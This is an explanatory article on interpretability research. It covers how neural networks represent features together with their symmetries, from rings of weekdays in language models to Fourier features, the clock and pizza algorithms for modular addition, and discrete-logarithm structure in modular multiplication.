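# Discovering features together with their geometry or symmetry in neural networks

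## What it means to find a feature and its symmetry together

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of it is a search for features, the properties of the input that a network encodes internally. Sometimes researchers find a feature and the rule it obeys in the same step, as an example with the days of the week shows. A language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, holds a vector of numbers at each layer and each position in the text. This vector, called its activation, is often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Researchers can feed the model many sentences that mention each day, then average the activations for each day at one layer to get seven vectors, one centroid per day. If these seven points, projected onto a suitable plane, form a ring in calendar order, and rotating the ring by 360/7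 degrees (a little over 51) carries each day onto the next and Sunday back onto Monday, then the ring is a feature and the rotation is its symmetry. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found rings of days in language models.

Researchers often picture a feature as a single direction in activation space, with more of the property present the further an activation lies along it. A ring does not fit on a line, so Engels and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as a function that maps each input in some subset of the possible inputs to a vector of *d* numbers. For the weekdays, *d* is two, and the network represents the two numbers in a plane inside its much larger activation space.

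To view that plane, a researcher projects the activations onto it. This means choosing two perpendicular directions of length one, *u* and *v*, and keeping only the numbers *u·x* and *v·x* for each activation *x*. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Another method is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Each dictionary vector is one direction, so a ring would tend to show up as a group of similar entries. Neither method uses the order of the days.

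The rule needs some vocabulary of its own. Shifts by a number of days can be combined and undone: five days on and then four days on make nine, which is the same as two. A set of operations with these properties, including one that does nothing, is a group. The seven shifts form a cyclic group, in which counting returns to the start after a fixed number of steps. A group representation assigns an invertible matrix to each operation, in such a way that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two operations. For the week, one such assignment gives "one day on" the matrix *R* that rotates a plane by 360/7 degrees, "two days on" the matrix *R*², and so on up to *R*⁷, which leaves everything where it was. (Machine learning papers also use "representation" loosely, for more or less anything a network holds about its input.)

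Equivariance ties the network to the group. Write *f* for the map from a day to its activation and ρ(*g*) for the matrix that belongs to the shift *g*. The condition, in the form that Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, give for matrices, is

$$f(g \cdot w) = \rho(g)\, f(w)$$

for every shift *g* and every day *w*. Advancing the day and then running the network gives the same activation as running the network and then turning the ring. To find a feature and its symmetry together is to find both halves of this equation, the map *f* and the matrices ρ. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) sets out that pair as the thing to learn.

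### Why the coordinates and the rule arrive together

In the coordinates of the ring's own plane, with its centre at the origin, the matrix for "one day on" is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.623 & -0.782 \\ 0.782 & 0.623 \end{pmatrix}$$

Anyone who has met a rotation matrix will recognise this one. The diagonal entries are equal, and the other two differ only in sign. Now record the same seven points in different coordinates, replacing each pair (*x*, *y*) with (2*x* + *y*, *x* + *y*). No information disappears, because the change can be undone. The rule becomes

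$$R' = \begin{pmatrix} 2.969 & -3.909 \\ 1.564 & -1.722 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix, *R*′, still takes each day to the next. Monday has moved from (1, 0) to (2, 1), and *R*′ sends it to about (2.03, 1.41), Tuesday's new position. But the ring has become an ellipse almost seven times as long as it is wide, so on a plot the week looks like a smear along a diagonal, and the four entries of *R*′ don't look like a rotation. Two properties of the rotation survive, as they would under any invertible linear scrambling. Seven applications of *R*′ return every point to its start, and the diagonal entries still add up to about 1.25, twice the cosine of 360/7 degrees. But someone has to think to check these properties, and few people would raise an unpromising matrix to the seventh power unless they already suspected a cycle of seven.

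In a real network the scrambling is likely to be worse, because the coordinates are individual neurons and the plane of the ring is usually tilted relative to every neuron's axis. Each neuron's activation then mixes the cosine and sine of the day's angle with whatever else the neuron encodes about the sentence. Someone who examines the neurons one at a time sees many waves, each shifted by a different amount and sampled at only seven points.

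If we can guess the rule, we can quickly find the coordinates. We number the days from 0 to 6, multiply the centroid of day *k* by the cosine of 360*k*/7 degrees, and add the seven results, then do the same with the sine. If there is a ring, the two sums span its plane, however the neurons are slanted relative to it. The rule is also easy to see once we have the coordinates, but finding either is hard when we start with neither.

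Even the right plane may not be enough to reveal the symmetry. Suppose the network represented moving forward one day as a rotation of three sevenths of a full turn. The days would still be evenly spaced on a circle, and the same rotation would still take each day to the next. But the order around the circle would be Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday, which would look jumbled to a viewer with no hypothesis.

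This problem is familiar in physics. Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, define a hidden symmetry as one that becomes manifest only in a new coordinate system that somebody must first discover. They say the usual method has been "scientists making inspired guesses". One of their examples is a weight on a spring. In suitable units, its position *x* changes at the rate *p*, its momentum, and *p* changes at the rate −*x*, so the pair (*x*, *p*) moves steadily round a circle. If the same motion is written with *a* = e^(x/2) − 1 and *b* = e^(p/2) − 1, the rates of change become (1 + *a*) ln(1 + *b*) and −(1 + *b*) ln(1 + *a*). The circular motion is still present, but a linear change of coordinates can no longer reveal it.

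In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) argued that a method should search for the coordinates and the equations at the same time, because a law that is simple in one coordinate system may be obscured in another. They found PCA of limited help because it does not account for how the system changes over time. Instead, they train an encoder, which produces new coordinates, together with a short equation for the motion in those coordinates. A single score penalises poor reconstruction of the data, wrong predictions of the rates of change, and the use of too many terms. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026), which builds on that work, still starts from the observation that the success of the equation search "depends strongly on the choice of coordinates".

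Work on symmetry takes the same approach. *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2023) splits a complicated transformation of the data into three steps: encode the data into new coordinates, apply a matrix there, and decode the result. The method learns the encoder, the decoder and the matrices jointly. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (Efe and Ozakin, 2026) starts from data that an unknown linear map has scrambled, much like the slanted ring. Efe and Ozakin assume that the hidden signal has the same statistics everywhere along its domain and that its correlations are local. They then search for transformations that preserve those statistics, and use the transformations as coordinates. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, including which way the axes run. A ring of days recovered this way would not show which point is Monday or which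 direction is forward in time.

In a trained network, the earlier layers may already have done the encoder's work, so that a symmetry that is highly nonlinear in the input text acts as a matrix by the middle of the network. Training doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to check each case. Searching with a rule in mind can also mislead, since the sums of cosines and sines above will return a pair of directions from almost any seven vectors, even if they don't form a ring.

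### Four claims in one picture

A reader can take a single plot of seven labelled points in a ring as evidence for at least four different claims, about arrangement, continuity, symmetry and use. Good evidence for one claim may be no evidence for another.

The weakest claim is about arrangement, that the centroids lie in a ring in calendar order. To support it, a researcher can fix the plane with one set of sentences, project the centroids of a fresh set onto it, and check their angles and distances from the centre. It also matters how much of the difference between the days lies in the plane, since a projection can discard most of the distance between two points. The centroids can form a ring even if the network stores the days as seven separate codes and its later layers respond only to a small neighbourhood around each code. In such a network, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday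 would produce either nothing or noise in the later layers.

That network lacks continuity. In a continuous representation, the points between the days also have a meaning. The natural candidate is time of day, with Monday evening somewhere on the arc from Monday to Tuesday. Sentences with an in-between meaning, such as "a few minutes before midnight on Monday", would support this if their activations fell on the arc. An intervention, which deliberately changes an activation during a run to see how the output changes, could also support it. The researcher would place the activation at successive points along the arc and check whether the output shifts gradually and in a sensible order. Drawing a smooth curve (usually called a manifold) through the centroids is not evidence by itself, because a smooth curve can pass through any seven points.

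A ring can be continuous and still have no symmetry. A model might spread Saturday and Sunday over half of a circle and crowd the five working days into the other half, perhaps because people write about their weekends in more detail. Every point on the circle could still stand for a definite time, but no matrix would map each day to the next. A matrix can cycle seven points in a plane only if they form a regular heptagon, or a stretched or sheared copy of one, and these points do not.

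Symmetry requires a single fixed matrix that takes each day's activation to the next day's. Higgins and colleagues note that if every state of the world has its own activation, some operation on the activations always matches the shift. The operation can look up which day a point stands for, advance the day, and look up the new point, which works for any seven distinct points, however scattered. Requiring the operation to be linear makes the claim testable. In a plane, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday already determine the matrix, so the other five steps test it. Applying the matrix three times should also advance any day by three.

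Yang and colleagues describe two pitfalls in this test. First, a matrix always leaves the origin fixed, so it cannot express the rotation of a ring centred elsewhere, say at (1, 1), until the researcher subtracts the mean. Second, if the points have collapsed onto a line, a matrix other than the identity may leave every point where it was, making the apparent symmetry trivial.

Even if the heptagon passes, the network may not use it. A model could answer "Which day comes three days after Friday?" from a memorised table, and read the day's name from a second copy stored in quite different directions. Deleting the plane that contains the ring would then leave every answer unchanged. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this kind of case to block letters thrown into a pond. Somebody with the right apparatus might decode the word from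 the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word. The paper lists three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for saying that a pattern of activation represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a task-relevant way, and the network must be capable of getting the feature wrong. A plot of a ring is relevant only to the first condition.

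Evidence that the model uses the plane has to come from interventions. A researcher can ablate the plane, which erases the information it holds, or patch it by copying in the values from a run on a different sentence. For the weekdays, the most telling test is to run the model on a question about Friday, rotate only the two coordinates in the plane by three steps, and see whether the answer moves by three days.

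Even with that result, the network might be using the ring without using its symmetry. For example, its later layers might have seven detectors, one for each stretch of the circle, that feed a memorised table of answers. Rotating Friday's point onto Monday's would then change the answer as predicted, but the network would be using the plane only to identify the day. A network that computed the answer by adding angles, as some small networks trained on modular addition do, would respond in the same way. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to trace what the later layers do with the angle.

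## Modular arithmetic: Fourier features and the rule they obey

Researchers have come closest to following an angle all the way through a network with a very small task, addition modulo a fixed number. Addition modulo 113 takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The numbers wrap around after 112, as the days of the week do after Sunday. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on this task and worked out from its weights how it computes its answers.

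The network is a one-layer transformer, the architecture that most language models use with many more layers. Its input is *a*, *b* and an equals sign. An embedding matrix gives each number a vector of 128 entries. Four attention heads move information from the positions of *a* and *b* to the equals sign, and 512 neurons transform that information. A final matrix turns the neurons' activations into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer *c*, and the network's answer is the *c* with the highest score. The embedding vectors are random before training, and nothing in the design marks 5 as the neighbour of 6, or 112 as the neighbour of 0.

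Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the rest, and thousands of passes through the data changed little. At around 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers could not have produced this jump, so the network must have learned something about addition.

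### From a periodic pattern to an algorithm

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a toy network that gave each number only two coordinates, so that they could plot the learned vectors directly. On modular addition, the numbers formed a circle. The researchers also plotted the first two principal components of a transformer's embeddings at several stages of training, and saw structure emerge when the transformer began to generalise.

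In the network modulo 113, Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed that the internal activity repeated at regular intervals as the inputs grew. The first attention head and the first neuron both showed clean stripes when he and his colleagues plotted them against *a* and *b*. The natural tool for a repeating pattern is the Fourier transform. Take any one of the 128 columns of the embedding matrix, which is a list of 113 numbers, one for each input. The transform writes this list as a constant plus 56 waves, where the wave of frequency *k* completes *k* cycles as the input runs from 0 to 112, and each wave has a cosine part and a sine part. (Frequencies above 56 repeat the ones below.)

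Every list of 113 numbers can be broken down into waves this way, so what matters is how many waves the embedding needs. A random embedding would spread its energy over all 56 frequencies, but in the trained network only six had appreciable size, and the later layers made significant use of five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies. At each one, the embedding has a Fourier feature, a pair of directions that encode the cosine and sine of the number at that frequency.

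These rings would have been hard to spot by eye. At frequency 14, adding one to a number turns its point by 14/113 of a full circle, about 45 degrees. The feature's period, the increase that brings a number back to the same point, is 113/14, or just over 8. The nearest neighbours of 0 on this ring are therefore 8 and 105, and a plot of it would look as jumbled as the ring of weekdays that advances by three sevenths of a turn. The network also holds five such rings in the same 128 coordinates, each in a different order.

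Once the Fourier feature is in hand, its rule comes with it. Write *w* for 2π*k*/113. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos w(a+1)\\ \sin w(a+1)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos w & -\sin w\\ \sin w & \cos w\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa\\ \sin wa\end{pmatrix}$$

for every *a*, so one fixed rotation carries each number to the next. This is a group representation of the cyclic group of additions modulo 113, and each frequency supplies a different one. Of the four claims that a picture of a ring can suggest, arrangement and symmetry thus stand or fall together here, to the extent that the embedding consists of these waves. Continuity hardly comes up, since the task has no number between 5 and 6. That leaves use, and most of the work went into it.

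Nanda and colleagues propose that the network adds by adding angles. The embedding supplies the cosines and sines of *wa* and *wb*. The middle of the network combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

The final matrix then compares the resulting angle with the angle of each candidate answer *c*:

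$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

For a given *c*, the values cos *wc* and sin *wc* are constants, so this last step is a weighted sum, which a matrix can do. The result is largest, at 1, when *c* equals *a* + *b* up to a multiple of 113. The network adds up these comparisons over its five frequencies to get the score of *c*. (Researchers later named this algorithm the clock.)

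The middle step is awkward because it needs products such as cos *wa* cos *wb*, and a network mostly computes weighted sums. Attention offers one way to multiply, because a head's output is the strength with which it attends to a position times the content it copies from there. In the first head, the attention paid to *a* was close to one half plus a wave of frequency 35 in *a* minus the same wave in *b*, a formula that captured 99% of the variance. The content it copied was mostly a wave of the same frequency, so the head's output contained products of waves. One other head did the same at frequency 52. The remaining two mainly amplified the embedding's waves, so the neurons must compute the other products.

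*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a handwritten solution in which it is easiest to see how neurons can multiply. It uses a simpler network with two layers, no attention, and neurons that square their input. Each neuron receives the sum of a cosine wave of *a* and a cosine wave of *b*, which have the same frequency but each have their own phase, or starting angle. Squaring this sum produces a term with twice the product of the two waves, which equals a wave in *a* + *b* plus a wave in *a* − *b*. Gromov sets the phase of the neuron's output weights to the sum of the two input phases. The phases then cancel in the term that depends on *a* + *b* − *c*, so this term adds up across neurons. The other terms keep random phases and average out if the layer is wide enough. When Gromov trained such networks, they learned periodic weights whose phases approximately followed the same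 sum rule. The solution also works for the more common neurons that set negative inputs to zero, but it needs a wider layer.

### The same sum modulo 7

The procedure is small enough to do by hand modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 9 leaves 2. At frequency 1, each step is 360/7 degrees. The number 5 sits at about 257 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and 4 sits at about 206 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The first identity gives

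(−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223,

and the second gives

(−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975.

A point with this cosine and sine lies at about 103 degrees, which is two steps round the circle. No separate step is needed to subtract 7, because 257 + 206 = 463 degrees is the same direction as 103 degrees.

The readout then scores each candidate *c* by the sum of cos(2π*k*(5 + 4 − *c*)/7) over the frequencies *k* in use. There are only three distinct frequencies modulo 7.

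| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.62. This margin shrinks as the modulus grows. Modulo 113, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, and a little noise could reverse the order. Each added frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so their high and low scores offset each other in the sum, while the right answer gains 1 every time. With all three frequencies modulo 7, the right answer totals 3 and every wrong answer totals −0.5.

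The network modulo 113 uses only five of the 56 frequencies. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 is a neighbour of 0 on that frequency's ring. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, which rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), so it takes a third, such as 52, to lower its total score. Which five frequencies the network uses seems to depend on chance in the starting weights. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from other random starts, and each used three or four key frequencies, with a different set each time.

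### How much of the network the account explains

Nanda and colleagues tested at several places whether the network actually runs the algorithm they proposed. They began with the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. If the readout compares angles as described, this matrix should contain only ten patterns, the cosine and sine waves in *c* at the five key frequencies, although it could contain up to 113. They rebuilt the matrix from those ten, and the leftover was less than 0.55% of the size of the original.

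Each of the ten patterns has a partner direction in the space of neuron activations, and the activation along that direction sets how much of the pattern goes into the scores. Under this account, the activation along the partner of cos *wc* should be proportional to cos *w*(*a* + *b*). Across all pairs of inputs, a single term of the predicted form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten directions. For frequency 41, the fitted activation along the cosine direction was 44.8 cos *wa* cos *wb* − 44.8 sin *wa* sin *wb*, which equals 44.8 cos *w*(*a* + *b*) by the trigonometric identity.

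A sum of five cosines with five adjustable weights explained 95% of the variance in the full set of scores, about 1.4 million numbers, one for each combination of *a*, *b* and *c*. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. The 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affected the scores only through the two waves of that frequency.

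This evidence does not rule out that the network does something else in the unexplained few per cent, or in the 79 neurons that did not fit. The interventions address this possibility by measuring changes in the loss, which is the network's average penalty for assigning less than full probability to the correct answer. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

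| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted expressions | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that follow cos *w*(*a* + *b*) and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten partner directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the ten partner directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

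The results on the ten directions are probably the strongest evidence in the paper. Deleting those ten directions out of 512 made the network perform worse than guessing uniformly. If the account had missed an important part of the computation, deleting the other 502 should have raised the loss, but it halved the loss, as though those directions were noise. Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the scores one at a time. The loss rose sharply for each of the five key frequencies, and removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

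Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, ran the same kind of test on a recurrent network, which reads its symbols one after another. The network had learned six frequencies modulo 113. Removing any single one left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so an experimenter who had found only one of the six rings, deleted it and measured accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the network did not use it. Accuracy fell to 87.3% with three frequencies removed, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five, and chance level (0.885%) with all six. These results are consistent with those from the transformer, because loss can rise a great deal before the right answer stops being the top prediction.

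Nanda and colleagues also applied two of their ablations to the network at each stage of training. The restricted loss is the loss with only the key frequencies left in the scores, and the excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its training pairs without the rings. From then until about pass 9,400, accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The rise in excluded loss means that the network was relying more and more on the rings, even for pairs it had memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. Both measures require knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the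 finished network.

The same tests also supported the account in the four networks with other random starts and, with looser fits in places, in networks with two layers and networks trained modulo 53 and 109. The fit was poorest where the researchers replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Those embeddings were not sparse, and with the lightest dropout the sum of cosines explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the scores. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies. They conclude that every network that generalised correctly runs some variation of the same algorithm, but this covers only the networks trained with weight decay.

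### Multiplication and the wrong Fourier transform

Small transformers learn multiplication modulo a prime about as readily as addition. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and took the Fourier transform of each embedding. Addition gave the familiar few peaks, while multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, with a lean towards cosines over sines. They also tracked the share of Fourier components at least half as large as the largest one. This share fell for addition as the network generalised, but stayed at 100% throughout for multiplication. They did not try to derive an algorithm from these results, and it was reasonable to suppose that multiplication needed a different and messier one.

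Another of their experiments, however, suggested that addition and multiplication can use the same attention heads and neurons, with only the embedding and output matrix having to change. They took a transformer that had learned addition, froze its attention heads and neurons, and trained only a new embedding and a new output matrix on multiplication. With limited training data, the frozen parts sped up the learning of multiplication, and frozen parts from multiplication did the same for addition. Frozen embeddings hindered learning.

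Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again, so they include every number except 0. A number whose powers do this is called a generator. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power to which we raise the generator to get that number.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, as with ordinary logarithms, but here the addition is modulo 6 because the powers repeat after six steps. For example, 4 and 5 have logarithms 4 and 5, which add to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. So the six nonzero numbers form a cyclic group under multiplication, as the weekdays do under addition, but their order around the circle is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A network that placed them in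 this order could multiply by adding angles, using the same intermediate steps as it would for addition.

A Fourier transform taken in the usual numerical order would not reveal such a ring. In the order of the logarithms, the slowest cosine wave round the multiplicative circle is visibly a wave, with values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. In the order 1 to 6, the values become 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1. When the ordinary transform, with period 7, is applied to the ring's cosine and sine coordinates and their energy is added together, each of the three frequencies gets exactly a third. A result in number theory about Gauss sums implies that the split is equal for every prime, so a single clean multiplicative ring always has a flat additive spectrum. Furuta and colleagues should therefore have seen "all frequencies about equally" if their network had learned something as simple as one such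 ring. But random vectors also give a roughly flat spectrum, so this observation doesn't distinguish the two.

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a short workshop paper, that the transform was at fault. Nguyen copied the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues, changed the task to multiplication modulo 113, and left out 0, which has no discrete logarithm. The network grokked between passes 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then took the Fourier transform of the same embedding twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once in the order of their discrete logarithms, with 3 as the generator. The waves of the second transform are the multiplicative characters, which do for multiplication what ordinary waves do for addition.

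| | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the spectrum (0 = flat, 1 = a single peak) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies above five times the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. When Nguyen reordered the plots of individual neurons by logarithm, patterns that had looked like noise became diagonal stripes, which indicate a wave that depends only on the sum of the two logarithms. The embedding and the neurons are the same in both columns, so only the reordering can explain the difference. Nguyen had little freedom to pick a favorable order, because the task fixes the order up to the choice of generator, and a different generator would only renumber the frequencies.

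Doshi, He and colleagues had already reordered weights by discrete logarithm in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024). They trained simple two-layer networks to multiply modulo 97 and found that the neurons became periodic after the reordering. They also extended Gromov's handmade solution to multiplication, which he had been unable to solve, by putting the discrete logarithm inside the cosines. Nguyen unfairly counts them among those who missed the pattern by using the additive transform. Nguyen adds the side-by-side comparison and the finding that a transformer needs only a few multiplicative frequencies, whereas the handmade solution uses all of them.

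The evidence is also much less complete than it is for addition. Nguyen writes out an algorithm step by step, but by analogy with the one for addition, and reports no ablations, so the case that the network uses these features rests on fits. An obvious experiment is available. Replacing an answer *c* with 113 − *c* adds 56 to its logarithm, and at an even frequency that shift amounts to a whole number of turns. Three of the four frequencies are even, so they give *c* and 113 − *c* identical scores, and only frequency 47 can separate them. If the four frequencies do all the work, deleting that one should leave a network that is right up to a sign and wrong about half the time. (Frequency 56 is peculiar in another way. Its wave takes only the values 1 and −1, so it is a pair of points rather than a ring, and it records whether a number is a perfect square modulo 113.)

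Nguyen's paper also has smaller gaps. The additive transform in its comparison has period 112 instead of 113, so it isn't quite the transform that earlier researchers used for addition modulo 113. This probably makes no difference, since the Gauss sums guarantee a flat result at the correct period too. Nguyen also states that the finding held for ten primes and in about 80% of random starts, but gives these figures only in the conclusion, without the data, and doesn't say what the other networks learned.

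A Fourier transform is defined for a particular group, so the features it finds depend on which group the researcher chose. If a few of 56 frequencies carry nearly all the energy of a hundred or so vectors, the pattern is unlikely to be chance, and the researcher very likely chose the right group. A flat spectrum is less informative because it shows only that this group is the wrong one, and the network may have learned another group or none. Furuta and colleagues were correct about the spectrum they measured, but inferring a complicated mechanism from its density would have been a mistake.

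*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies multiplication that no single group can describe, modulo numbers that are not prime, chiefly 165 (3 × 5 × 11). Multiplying by 5 modulo 165 cannot be undone, since 5 × 1 and 5 × 34 both leave 5, so no invertible matrix can represent it. But the numbers fall into eight classes according to the largest factor they share with 165, and within each class multiplication can be undone, with one member playing the role of 1. Modulo 6, for instance, 2 and 4 form such a class, and 4 plays the role of 1, since 4 × 2 leaves 2 and 4 × 4 leaves 4.

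Chen and colleagues split a trained transformer's embedding into these classes and applied to each class the Fourier transform of its own group. In each of the five classes large enough to analyse, a subset of the frequencies accounted for over 94% of the energy. They propose that the network first identifies the product's class and then picks the answer by comparing angles within that class. The sparsity is most persuasive for the largest class, which has 80 members. The smallest of the five has eight, and with so few frequencies, it is much less surprising that a subset carries most of the energy.

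## Disputes over which algorithm the same features serve

A sparse Fourier spectrum shows which group the numbers follow and where the rings lie, but two networks with the same rings can compute with them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight every position equally. Both networks mastered the task and placed the numbers on near-perfect circles, but only the one with ordinary attention behaved as the clock algorithm predicts.

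### Averaging instead of multiplying

The clock algorithm has to multiply waves, and ordinary attention is one way to do this. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings. Zhong and colleagues worked out how a network can compute the answer from this sum, or equally from the average, and named the method the pizza algorithm.

A clock face with the numbers 0 to 11 placed 30 degrees apart illustrates how the Pizza algorithm works. The pairs 1 and 3, 0 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 modulo 12. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint between 0 and 4, which is closer to the centre. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies on the opposite side of the centre, in the direction of 8. All three midpoints fall on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite slices, which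 give the algorithm its name.

In symbols, the average of the two points is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This differs from the point the clock would produce in two ways. The angle is only half of what it should be, and the distance from the centre shrinks as *a* and *b* move apart on the ring. Absolute values can repair the angle, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2*t*. They are also easy to build from ReLU neurons, the common kind that set negative inputs to zero. So the network can compute

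$$\tfrac12\,|\cos wa+\cos wb|-\tfrac12\,|\sin wa+\sin wb|\;\approx\;\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b)$$

and the same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. (The trained network used a more complicated combination to the same effect.) The last step is the same as in the clock, so the score of a candidate *c* is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

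The clock's score is the second factor alone. The pizza has a weakness that the clock doesn't, because nothing on this ring corrects for the shrunken radius. On a clock face, for example, 5 + 11 and 0 + 6 have different answers, but both pairs have their midpoint at the exact centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish them. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get very small scores.

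Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three rings left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to a small change in the embedding of *a* and to the same change in the embedding of *b*. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses agree. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing *a*'s embedding depends on *b*'s embedding, so the responses generally differ. A high value therefore rules out the clock, but it is weak evidence for the pizza in this case, because constant attention gives the neurons something close to the sum, and the value would be high whatever they computed from it.

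Distance irrelevance is more informative. It is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the spread over all pairs. The ratio is low when the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm.

The researchers also reduced the embedding of the constant-attention network to one ring at a time and compared all 205,379 of its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance on each of three rings, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A formula from the wrong algorithm can evidently fit quite well if it shares a factor with the right one, so a moderately good fit is weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

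With one ring left, the constant-attention network answered only 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*. More rings help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one ring is usually closer together on another. The network had also learned three companion rings at twice the frequencies of the main ones. On a companion ring the midpoint already has the full angle *w*(*a* + *b*), with no need for absolute values, and the network reads it with a minus sign:

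$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

When two numbers are opposite on the main ring, the first cosine is −1 and the companion ring supports the right answer most strongly. The companion ring works against the right answer when the two numbers are equal, but the main ring's support is strongest there. With all six rings, accuracy returned to 100%.

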